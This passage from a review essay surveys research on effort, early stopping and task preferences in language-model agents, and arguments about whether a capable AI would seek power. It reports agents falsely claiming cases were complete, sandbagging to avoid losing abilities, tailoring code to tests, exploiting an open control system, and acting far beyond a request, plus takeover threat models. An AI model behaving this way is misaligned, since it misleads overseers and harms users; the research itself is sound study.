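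Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task, or told it that its answer didn't matter, so there was no point in bothering. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement worsened them, most clearly with five blocks. Even when encouraged, the model scored far below its predicted score. If it had only misjudged how much accuracy its user wanted, encouragement should have closed more of the gap.

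The measure has several weaknesses. It works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and only if the model tries its hardest on each part. A model that measured carelessly in both settings would appear less able but fully goal-directed. The model also has to understand how the parts fit together, and on three of the four tasks it needed a hint that its first idea might not be the best. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that took too many steps, which mostly affected the smaller models. The cause of a low score is also unclear. For example, training may have taught a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times.

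The tasks are now too easy to rank the strongest models. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already so close to the maximum that Everitt and colleagues couldn't be certain either model fell short of it. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the results of their own actions, which made systematic testing difficult.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves across a grid towards a goal. Its behavioural test compares the agent with a perfect player, so a low score could reflect either poor navigation or low motivation. The study also probes the network's internal activity and recovers a rough map of the grid and the agent's planned steps. Similar probes could help show whether an agent that stops early still represents the work it has left.

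### Cases that agents closed too soon

Newer models still stop early on longer and messier work. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases from patient advocates, who help people get the medical care they have been prescribed. In one case, the agent has to find out which insurance plan will pay for a patient's new walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. The agent can take up to 150 actions, such as making calls and submitting forms, and it ends the case with a tool named "finish".

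Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for 1,974 runs in total. In 1,053 of these, the agent didn't achieve everything the case required. It called "finish" with work still open in 744 of the incomplete runs (71%) and reached the action limit in only 219. Almost all the agents that finished early had done some of the work. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 46 actions per case, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the limit.

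The agent can't have stopped early to save actions for something else, because it had no other case waiting, its instructions showed how many actions it had left, and unused actions were worth nothing.

Vasudevan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to planning. They gave two models a route known to work for each case and measured how often the models met every requirement without breaking a rule, such as the ban on sharing records without the patient's consent. With the route, this rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

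The models could clearly do the work once they knew what it was, but the experiment doesn't show that they were unable to find a route themselves. A supplied route saves the effort of searching, so it would also help an agent that could search but was reluctant to. It also shows which steps remain, which would help an agent that wrongly believed the case was complete. Some may have stopped for that reason, since they had no list of required outcomes.

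Their final reports are consistent with this. Reviewers found 717 reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of them (32%) were wrong. The reports alone don't show whether an agent sincerely believed it had finished, and so needs a better way to check its work, or knew that work remained and misreported it.

Reducing the models' reasoning lowered the share of fully successful runs to 10.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 17.0% for Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark's rate of achieving the required outcomes fell by only 8.5 percentage points, so its additional failures came mainly from breaking rules rather than leaving cases unfinished.

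Agents didn't seem to break rules to save work. When the same model achieved the required outcomes on the same case both with and without breaking a rule, the run that broke a rule took six more steps on average. Many of these agents worked hard but still failed to ask for permission.

### Quitting when a shortcut is forbidden

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, stopped early more often on one task when a forbidden shortcut was available. In November 2026, Goodhart Labs, a group that tests models for cheating, compared the model's runs with and without the shortcut. With the shortcut, 12 of 17 runs ended within three minutes, compared with 6 of 19 without it. The model worked for an average of 3.9 minutes with the shortcut and 12.3 minutes without it.

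In Goodhart Labs' interpretation, Fable 5.2 judged the task infeasible. This is plausible, since an obvious but forbidden way to reach a target could suggest that no permitted way exists. A general aversion to work wouldn't predict the difference, because forbidding a shortcut doesn't make the honest work take more effort.

The sample is small. If the shortcut made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the share of early endings about 4% of the time. Results on other tasks were mixed, so the effect may be limited to this kind of task.

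Another possibility is that the model recognised a test of its honesty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) of Goodhart Labs added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without the line. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author describes these results as very tentative.

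If Fable 5.2 thought the task was really a test of whether it would cheat, it may have considered the test passed once it had avoided the shortcut. It would then have stopped even if it thought the task was feasible. Evidence that the task can be done honestly should keep an agent working if it would otherwise stop because it thinks the task is infeasible, but an agent that thinks it has already passed a test of honesty needs to know that the result matters too.

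Fable 5.2 does not cheat simply to avoid work. On a programming task with a flawed scoring system, peralice found that the model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tailored its code to the test cases. It put this effort into raising the score instead of doing the task as intended.

### Performing badly on purpose

An agent that can tell when it is being tested could sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and a document saying that developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored too well. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when a high score had no such consequence.

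So a model can hold back when it has a reason to. None of the early stopping described above has an obvious reason of this kind, because the GPT-4 users and the patients gave the model nothing to gain by failing. The suspicion that a model is holding back is more serious when it does well in ordinary use but badly on a test whose results could lead to restrictions on it, such as a test of dangerous abilities.

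Everitt and colleagues' measure would catch only careless sandbagging. If the tower builder measures well when that is its whole task but builds a poor tower, its score falls to 0.75. If it also measures badly on purpose, the predicted height of its tower might fall to 16.8 centimetres, the height it actually builds. Its score would then be 1, and it would look like an honest agent of limited ability.

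A sandbagging agent should improve once a high score no longer threatens something it is trying to protect, even if the work is just as long, whereas shortening the work should improve an effort-averse agent's performance even if the consequences stay the same. If brief training on correct answers improves an agent far faster than a model that has to learn the skill, the agent may already have had the ability.

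### Agents that should have stopped

Many of these tests treat an unfinished task as a failure, but stopping is sometimes the right response. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that a window seat is available before it cancels the flight. In *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some models cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, leaving the customer with no flight.

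The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or conflicting evidence. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses would score zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at ordinary tasks had little to do with knowing when to stop. Each model tried each task only once, and another language model judged the final replies, so small differences in rank may not mean much. The results are still a reason not to train agents simply to keep going, because an agent that never gives up would fail one task in every pair.

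An agent can also save effort by acting too soon. One that cancels the flight immediately has skipped a check, just as the tower builder skipped measurements. An observer who counted only finished tasks would call the flight agent diligent and the tower builder lazy.

Agents can also work much harder than a request seems to need. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (June 2026), the programmer Simon Willison described asking Fable 5 why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared on a web page. While he was away from his computer, the agent opened several browsers, worked out its own way to take screenshots, and built test pages. It edited the application so that a simulated key press would open the right menu, then wrote a small web server to collect measurements from the page. After Fable 5 ran into a safety restriction, an older Claude model took over and completed the two-line fix.

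At full price, the session would have cost about $12. Willison was fascinated, but also alarmed at what such a persistent agent could do if somebody tricked it into following malicious instructions. Some of the work may have been reasonable, since nobody knew at the start that two lines would be enough. But the agent edited the application and controlled its user's browsers without first checking whether a small visual fault justified doing so.

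Five months later, another version of Fable was abandoning a task within four minutes on average. The versions and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the model became lazier, but it does make it risky to call a model lazy or persistent based on one kind of work. Everitt and colleagues found a fairly stable ranking across their tasks, but all of them involved stacking blocks.

### Separating the explanations

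The table gives the explanation that best fits each case of low output, the main alternative, and an experiment that could distinguish them.

| Case | Best-fitting explanation | Main alternative | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in late 2023 | Unknown; perhaps an update lowered its standard for a finished answer | The update reduced its ability | Give the old and new versions the same requests, then list any parts they left out and ask for those |
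| Tower of Hanoi with many disks | Inability to write out every move correctly | A learned price on tokens | Reward a correct answer more highly, or reduce the charge for thinking |
| Too few measurements of blocks | A low standard for accuracy | Sensitivity to the cost of measuring | Let one action return ten measurements |
| Patient cases closed too soon | Inability to find the remaining steps | A mistaken belief that the case is complete | Reject the first attempt to finish and say only that something is missing |
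| Fable 5.2 with a forbidden shortcut | A mistaken belief that the task is infeasible | A standard already met, because it didn't cheat | Show that someone has completed the task honestly |

In the block experiment, a satisficer that weighs the effort of each action should collect more measurements in total when one action returns ten, while a satisficer with a fixed standard of accuracy should collect about as many as before, in fewer actions.

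In the patient cases, telling the agent that something is missing corrects its mistaken belief but doesn't tell it how to find what is missing. If the agent then finds and completes the missing steps, it had the ability all along. If it searches widely and still fails, inability is the better explanation. If it makes one cursory attempt and tries to finish again, the researchers could raise the value of success or reduce the effort of searching, and see whether it continues.

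None of the cases gives clear evidence that an agent stopped because it was averse to work. The block measurements come closest, since the models were capable of better results but didn't produce them, but a low standard explains this equally well. To test for an aversion to work, researchers should vary the amount of work while keeping the goal, the instructions and the chance of success the same. They should also include tasks that the agent ought to abandon, because an agent that obeys every signal to continue would otherwise appear to be no longer lazy.

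## Whether language models prefer less work, and whether preference changes their effort

Letting a model choose what to do, or how much, is a more direct way to look for an aversion to work. The easiest method is to ask it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, all now old, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Coding tasks tended to score high and repetitive ones low. One model gave counting to a billion a low score, explaining that it was "Not motivated due to the repetitive and time-intensive nature". The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second answers.

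A model can rate a task without having to do it, and its rating might only repeat what a person would say. Nahum and colleagues therefore gave the models pairs of tasks and told them to pick one and do it. The researchers stopped each model after it announced its choice, but they hadn't warned it that they would. When a model picked the same task twice, it had, in separate sessions, rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other.

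Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which show in choices, from stated preferences, such as ratings. The distinction is less clear for a language model than for a person, because the model's ratings and choices are both text. But a model that chooses the longer of two jobs then has to produce the longer answer, so its choice affects how much work it does.

### A short list or a long one

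In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice between two lists of the same kind of work, one twice as long as the other. The model had to name its choice on the first line and then complete that list. The tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. The choices ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160, except for metaphors, which take longer to write and stopped at 16 against 32. Each model made 900 choices.

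Wang and colleagues used tokens as their measure of effort, including any reasoning before the answer. For each model and kind of work, they fitted a curve to the choices:

P(chooses shorter) = σ(a + b log₂T)

T is the average number of tokens the shorter list takes, and σ converts any number into a probability. If b is positive, the model favours the shorter list more strongly as the lists grow. Averaging the curve over the model's usual range of lengths gives one score for each kind of work. The tedium gap is the score for tedious work minus the score for creative work.

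Most models chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious, and the gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never do, which could easily be chance with so few models. The trend had the same direction on six other measures of capability, but its strength varied a lot. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can't show whether the trend continues in the newest models.

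### Why tedium is not effort

An agent that disliked all work equally would have no tedium gap, because it would always choose the shorter list.

| Agent | Chooses shorter when tedious | Chooses shorter when creative | Tedium gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes all work | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Dislikes only tedious work | 90% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Likes creative work, doesn't mind tedium | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |

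A learned aversion to producing tokens would make models choose the shorter list more often for both tedious and creative work, so it would largely cancel out of the gap between the two rates. Detecting it requires looking at each rate separately. Among models that don't reason first, the more capable ones chose the shorter tedious list more often, which accounts for most of the growth in their gap. Among reasoning models, the more capable ones also chose the longer creative list more often, whereas a growing aversion to tokens would have made them choose it less often.

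So an aversion to some kinds of work fits the evidence on language models better than a general aversion to effort. People's avoidance of mental effort seems different, since participants in Kool's card experiments preferred the deck that let them keep making the same judgement.

The models may have been avoiding errors rather than tedium. The tedious tasks have right answers, unlike the creative ones, and the models were told not to show any working. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right, but only a 20% chance with 160. A model aiming for a perfect answer would choose the shorter list even if it had no aversion to tedium, but it would have no such reason to avoid writing more metaphors.

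Another possibility is that models react to the number of items, which the prompt states. If a temperature takes 5 tokens and a metaphor takes 25, then 80 temperatures are as long as 16 metaphors. A model that avoids long lists of items would therefore look averse to tedium when the researchers compare lists with the same number of tokens.

Position bias is another possible cause of the rise with capability. In two other experiments by Wang and colleagues, many models favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Because the order of the lists is random, a model that always takes the first will pick the shorter one half the time, and its gap will be zero. Some weaker models may therefore have ignored the lists rather than been content with tedious work. This explains less about the reasoning models, whose position bias was much weaker.

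Researchers could separate these explanations by letting the model use a calculator, which would remove most of the errors, and by hiding the number of items. If the gap remained, tedium would be a better explanation.

### Free time

An agent made directly worse off by every hour of work should stop once nothing worthwhile remains, even if it has time left. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this by telling models they had some free time and could do whatever they liked. The models had a command line and web access for up to ten turns, and could end the session at any time.

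When offered free time, more capable models tended to make more tool calls (a correlation of 0.65 with capability) and take more turns (0.66), and they more often used all ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The trend is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of activity that grows with capability. But some weaker models quit because the tools confused them, so part of the trend reflects skill. A model trained to be helpful may also treat an offer of free time as a request to do something.

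When the prompt asked only for writing on any subject, the models mostly wrote the same kind of essay, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". Wang and colleagues turned some of these essays into questions that could have prompted them, such as one about what makes fungi so special, and mixed them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred answering the essay-based questions to every category of real ones. Wang and colleagues call this leisure-seeking, but answering such a question is still work. The models were choosing between subjects and had no option to do nothing.

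### Preferences learned from people

Human writing is full of complaints about dull work, so a model might avoid alphabetising because people do. Wang and colleagues argue that the preference is emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain it. Companies sell these models partly to do tedious work and have no reason to teach them to avoid it. This is a good argument that the preference wasn't trained deliberately, but models could still have learned it by imitating people. More capable models may also be better at predicting what a person would find dull, which would make the gap grow with capability.

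The comparison at equal length is quite consistent with the models imitating people. Generating a token takes about as much computation in a temperature task as in a metaphor task, yet the models treated the two kinds of work differently, as people would.

Nahum and colleagues compared the models with people more directly. They asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical person or an AI system would be to do each of 60 tasks. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for people and 0.39 with those for AI. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people thought would appeal to a person but not to an AI. A language model can't do this work, so its rating probably comes from what people have written about it.

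*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) shows that training a model on articles can change its task preferences. The researchers trained copies of one model on invented articles about why people use AI, then used Wang's method to offer the models tasks that would benefit different parties. The original model preferred helping its user to helping a third party by 1.57 on their scale. In copies trained on articles about users who exploit others, the preference fell to 0.15. The result was less clear in a second model. The experiment didn't test preferences about tedious tasks, but similar training on articles about people who enjoy alphabetising would.

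A preference learned by imitation would still be real in the behavioural sense. An imitated aversion should be strongest for jobs that people consider dull, whereas one that came from a length penalty should increase with the number of tokens a task requires.

### Working harder for a preferred result

A model that prefers one task to another may still do both equally well. In Nahum's study, models' ratings before a task correlated with their performance, as judged by another language model, at 0.33, and their ratings afterwards at 0.41. The ratings therefore account for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. They correlated more weakly with answer length, at 0.18 to 0.30.

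These correlations don't show that motivation improves the work. No model could complete some of the tasks, such as counting to a billion, and a model that recognised this would give a low rating and then get a low score. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, discussed below, raises the same objection, that when a model reports liking a task, it may just be predicting that it will do the task well.

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing who benefits from it. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) first had five unnamed frontier models rank 72 possible recipients of donations. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice matched their own rankings almost perfectly. The models also refused to advise more often when asked about recipients they had ranked low.

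The models then answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize money to a particular recipient if the answers were correct. Two models were slightly more accurate when they had ranked the recipient highly, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. For one of the models that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on tasks that required several steps with tools, including computer-security puzzles, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

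Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs a correct answer. They had also switched off as much of the models' reasoning as they could, which gave the models less opportunity to consider who would benefit.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used writing tasks, where a model has more room to do better or worse. Seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each piece was an entry in a competition, and if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving 60 giant pandas. Zhou and Ackerman had already worked out how each model ranked the outcomes from its choices between pairs of them. A panel of three language models then compared pairs of pieces, one written for an outcome in the top third of the ranking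 and one for an outcome in the bottom third, without seeing the outcomes.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from an even split, and its margin of error rules out a rate much above 54%. Telling the models to try harder worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It lengthened essays by about 17 words and failure reports by about 66, and a separate model rated the essays' arguments as deeper. So the models could have written better, but a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do so.

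Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. Larger differences in ranking didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Even an offer to save 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. The models wrote worse when the sponsor promised something harmful, such as research into biological weapons, so they were processing the part of the prompt about the sponsor.

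*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiment, includes a reader's objection that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. Its author replies that harmful outcomes did affect the models' writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' reasoning seldom showed suspicion. The first point is less convincing, because a model trained to avoid the subject of biological weapons might write worse whenever it comes up, even if the model doesn't believe the scenario. The prompt also told models to "Focus solely on the essay topic", which may have discouraged them from thinking about the pandas.

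The post also reports that a strong appeal for effort didn't raise scores on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, and concludes that models already do their best on these. But Sun and colleagues found that higher effort settings do raise scores on mathematics problems, so the models could have done better. The appeal may not have made them think for longer.

### Paying a machine

Economists often measure how hard people work by giving them dull tasks and paying for each correct answer. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight such tasks, including adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. The models got 68.6% right when promised 50 cents for each correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no payment. Telling them to act as human participants made no difference either. Each condition had 3,680 answers,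 so an average gain of three percentage points would probably have shown up.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have "no effort margin to adjust" because each question triggers a fixed computational process. This isn't true of reasoning models, which can vary how long they think, but the experiment left them little room to do so. The researchers set models with adjustable effort to high, and counted an answer as wrong if the reasoning and answer together exceeded 2,048 tokens. The models also added numbers perfectly without payment, so payment couldn't improve their addition scores.

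Money was also an odd incentive, because a model has no bank account and nothing to buy. Nahum and colleagues found that promising their models $1,000 made them more likely to choose a task, but didn't reliably make them do it better. Even with no use for money, the models may have learned that people choose well-paid work.

### Choosing and working

These results are easier to reconcile once we separate what each study changed.

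| What changed | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Nahum and colleagues | Models chose tasks they had rated higher, and did them somewhat better |
| The amount and kind of work | Wang and colleagues | Models chose less of it more often when it was tedious |
| Who benefits | Slama and colleagues | Advice followed preference, while accuracy barely changed |
| What a win would fund | Zhou and Ackerman | No improvement for preferred outcomes, worse writing for harmful ones |
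| Payment to the model | Belotti and colleagues | No change in accuracy |
| The instruction | Zhou and Ackerman | Much better writing when told to try harder |

A model's preferences predict what it picks or recommends when asked, but they have little effect on how well it does a job it already has. Instructions affect the work much more. In Nahum's study, a warning that effort would make no difference led to shorter and worse answers in all five models, as did similar discouragement in Everitt's block-stacking tests. The warning also told the models there was no point in trying hard, so they may simply have done as they were told.

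An agent that weighs effort against the value of the result should work harder when the result is worth more to it. Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, although they could have. Either those outcomes gave them no reason to write well, or they weren't weighing effort against anything. They behaved more like satisficers whose standard for a finished essay came from the prompt, so asking for a better essay raised the standard but offering to save more pandas didn't.

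The evidence that language models are averse to effort, in the behavioural sense, is mixed. Their choices respond to the amount of work when it is tedious, as effort aversion would predict, although the risk of errors could also explain this. On assigned tasks, their effort doesn't respond to the stakes as it would if they weighed effort against the stakes. None of these studies directly penalised effort while the models worked, for instance by deducting points for each token.

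A model that would have picked 80 temperature conversions if given the choice may still complete all 160 when someone assigns them. An agent that plans its own day has more opportunity to act on its preferences, because it decides which jobs to do.

### A preference inside the network

Choices alone can't show whether a model has an internal variable for how much it favours a task. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a variable in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model many pairs of tasks, fitted a score for each task to the model's choices, and trained a probe to estimate that score from the network's activity as it read the task. On new tasks, the correlation between the estimate and the score was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It was only slightly lower for tasks on topics absent from the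 probe's training.

If the model prefers mathematics, a probe could succeed just by recognising mathematics problems. Gilg and colleagues tested for this by changing the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised both the probe's estimates for tasks about cheese and the model's tendency to choose them. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe switched from scoring harmless tasks higher to scoring harmful ones higher, but a probe trained on the text alone, using a separate program, did not.

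The probe defines a direction in the network's activity. They then pushed Gemma's activity along that direction while it read one task, and in the opposite direction while it read the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's score easily made Gemma avoid it, but raising a task's score did little, perhaps because Gemma already favoured most harmless tasks.

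This is good evidence that Gemma has a variable for task preference that shapes its choices. The evidence for Qwen is much weaker, because the same intervention had no comparable effect. Gilg and colleagues didn't test whether the variable represents the cost of effort in either model. They didn't vary the length of a task while keeping its content the same, or measure whether a higher score led to more careful work.

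*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, comes closest to addressing tedium. It describes prompts that told Gemma it was passionate about cheese but found mathematics "tedious and draining", then offered it problems such as a mathematics question about cheese. The model's choices and the probe's estimates shifted together, so Gemma can represent a dislike of tedious work when a prompt gives it one. Running the probe on Wang's short and long lists could begin to show whether Gemma also represents such a dislike by default.

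The earlier report also provides evidence about imitation. A probe trained on a version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text predicted the finished model's preferences on new subjects with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the finished model and 0.35 for a simple analysis of the wording. Much of the information behind the preferences was therefore present before anyone trained the model to be helpful. That information may have only described what people tend to like until later training made it guide the model's choices.

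Any such preference also depends on the role a model is playing. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found in the default assistant steered the choices of six other characters too, including some with very different preferences. A model that avoids alphabetising as an assistant might therefore choose it when prompted to play a devoted librarian.

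## Whether a capable AI would bother to seek power

The preferences in these experiments were about small jobs, such as whether to convert 80 temperatures or 160. A far more capable AI might one day be able to take control of a company or a country, and people disagree about whether it would make the effort.

### Cutting corners

A sceptical argument from 2025 starts from the premise that training often rewards the wrong behaviour, but reaches a fairly reassuring conclusion. For example, a researcher might want to breed mice that are good at mazes, but only be able to measure how long the cheese takes to disappear. If the walls have weak spots, a mouse that squeezes through them beats one that learns the route. The researcher therefore breeds from the mice that cheat, and blocking one gap just sends them to the next.

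AI training can go wrong in the same way. One system was supposed to grasp a virtual ball, and people judged its attempts through a camera. It learned to hold its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Another was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, and it earned reward for raising the bottom of the red block. It turned the red block upside down. Companies also want models that use little computation, and users often reward flattery. According to the sceptical argument, these pressures will produce AI that deceives, flatters and cuts corners.

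Such an AI would probably not try to conquer the world, which is extremely difficult and dangerous. It might hide some money, pay people to protect it, and stop seeking more power once humans would rather tolerate it than fight it. It could still do great damage, for example if a government relied on its false reports.

But laziness about assigned work doesn't imply laziness about an AI's own goals. Someone may do the minimum at the office because they train for a marathon every evening. Similarly, the agent with four hours and two tasks looked lazy to whoever had assigned the task it dropped. The mouse in the maze isn't lazy about cheese, since it takes the fastest route it can find, but the maze doesn't test how much cheese it would want if it could have any amount.

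Corner-cutting could therefore come from an AI that dislikes work, one that cares only about its score, or one with ambitions that its assignments don't serve. The experiments on early stopping and task choice give no sign that current models neglect their work to pursue large projects of their own, and little sign that they dislike work in general.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that companies won't want lazy AI. He supports this with a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 scanned the network, found a control system that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This was a shortcut, but finding it took persistence. Yudkowsky argues that training on harder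 problems will produce more of this persistence.

His argument has the same gap as the sceptical one, because an AI's persistence on assigned tasks tells us little about what other goals it has. He compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn, but Stockfish has no aims beyond winning at chess.

Some people expect training to produce broad goals because trainers can reward an AI for cutting down trees in many more places than they can reward it for cutting down one particular tree. Sceptics reply that an AI that fells a neighbour's tree gets its owner sued, and that hiding it would take cunning and resources, so training should favour an AI that leaves the neighbour's tree alone. This argument works for common offences that people notice, but a real chance to take over a country would rarely come up in training.

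### Trading with people or replacing them

Opportunity cost can count for or against seeking power. An AI that spends a year taking over factories gives up whatever else it could have done in that time. But if it leaves land and energy to people, it gives up whatever it could have done with those resources.

The hope that a powerful AI would prefer to trade rests on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in something if producing it means giving up less of other things than it would for another producer. For example, if an AI and a person can both write reports and carry out repairs, the person has a comparative advantage in repairs when each repair means giving up fewer reports than it would for the AI.

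| | Reports in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Reports given up for one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it can still gain from trade. If it pays two reports for each repair, the person can spend an hour on two repairs and get four reports, instead of writing one. The AI would have had to give up ten reports to do the repairs itself, so it gains six. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues on these lines that people can specialise and trade with AI because the two are far from perfect substitutes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task about as well as people can.)

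Yudkowsky replies that this calculation assumes people will still be there to trade. The person in the example needs food, land and energy. If the AI could use what the person consumes in an hour to run for three more minutes, it would write five more reports, which is fewer than the six it gains from trade, so it would do better to trade. If it could run for six more minutes, it would write ten more, so it would do better to take the resources.

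If the AI becomes twice as fast at both jobs, each repair still takes it as long as five reports, so it still gains six reports by trading. But three more minutes are now worth ten reports. Even if the person accepted a single report for both repairs, the AI would gain only nine from trading. Comparative advantage still holds, but it no longer protects the person. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people did not always find worth feeding once they had cars. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the theory identifies who should do which job, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on.

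So far, this section has assumed that the AI gives up nothing to take the resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an early forum post, argues that comparative advantage makes an AI trade only if people already have some protection. Without it, a very efficient AI might try to seize someone's resources even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. An attempt with those odds makes sense only if the AI would lose almost nothing by failing. Suppose the AI could gain ten reports an hour by taking the resources or six by trading, and a failed attempt would end the trade and lose it 100 reports. For an attempt to be better than trading, the AI would need a 96% chance of success if the gains lasted one hour, but only about 60% if they lasted 1,000 hours.

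*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that even an AI that cares nothing for people may hold back. In the simplest case, the AI wants zinc that people own. It would steal the zinc if it expected to go unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than be punished for stealing it. People can credibly threaten punishment when punishing a theft would leave them better off than tolerating it.

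Thompson then considers cases where people have fewer protections. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, the AI has a reason not to take so much that they leave. If they can't leave, a patient AI will tax them instead of taking everything, because it benefits when they keep producing. The worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

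Suppose people produce 100 units a year as long as the AI takes only half, but stop producing if it ever takes everything. If the AI values each year at 90% of the one before, its 50 units a year are worth 500 in total, compared with 100 from taking everything once. But if the AI could use the same land and power stations to produce 80 units a year by itself, those would be worth 800, so a patient AI would replace the people. Thompson's argument treats people as the producers of what the AI wants, and it no longer holds if the AI could get more by producing it without them.

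### The price of sparing Earth

The solar system has plenty of room and energy, but that doesn't guarantee that a superintelligent AI would leave people alone, as some hope it would. Yudkowsky calculates that only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light reach Earth. If an AI were collecting the rest, letting Earth keep its share would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford that, but he wouldn't necessarily give $77 to any particular person who asked.

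Suppose an AI's utility is proportional to the energy it collects, and it also places some value on humanity's survival. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so the AI will spare Earth if it values humanity's survival at more than that fraction of the utility it would get from the whole Sun. A tiny amount of concern would therefore be enough, but an AI with none would take that light however little it gained.

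An AI could also spare Earth without caring about people. If a few power stations' worth of energy satisfied its goal completely, more sunlight would be useless to it. A lazy AI might leave Earth alone because taking it would require more effort than the gain justified. Since that effort would be needed only once, it would deter a patient AI less.

The small fraction is also misleading in two ways. First, it applies only once the AI can collect nearly all the Sun's light. While the AI is still confined to Earth, the land and power stations people use may be a large share of what it can reach, so it would need to care much more about people to leave them alone. Second, an AI that valued human survival might keep people alive on its own terms. Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would power everyone's bodies, so an AI could supply that small part of the sunlight reaching Earth and take the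 rest.

### When thinking gets cheaper

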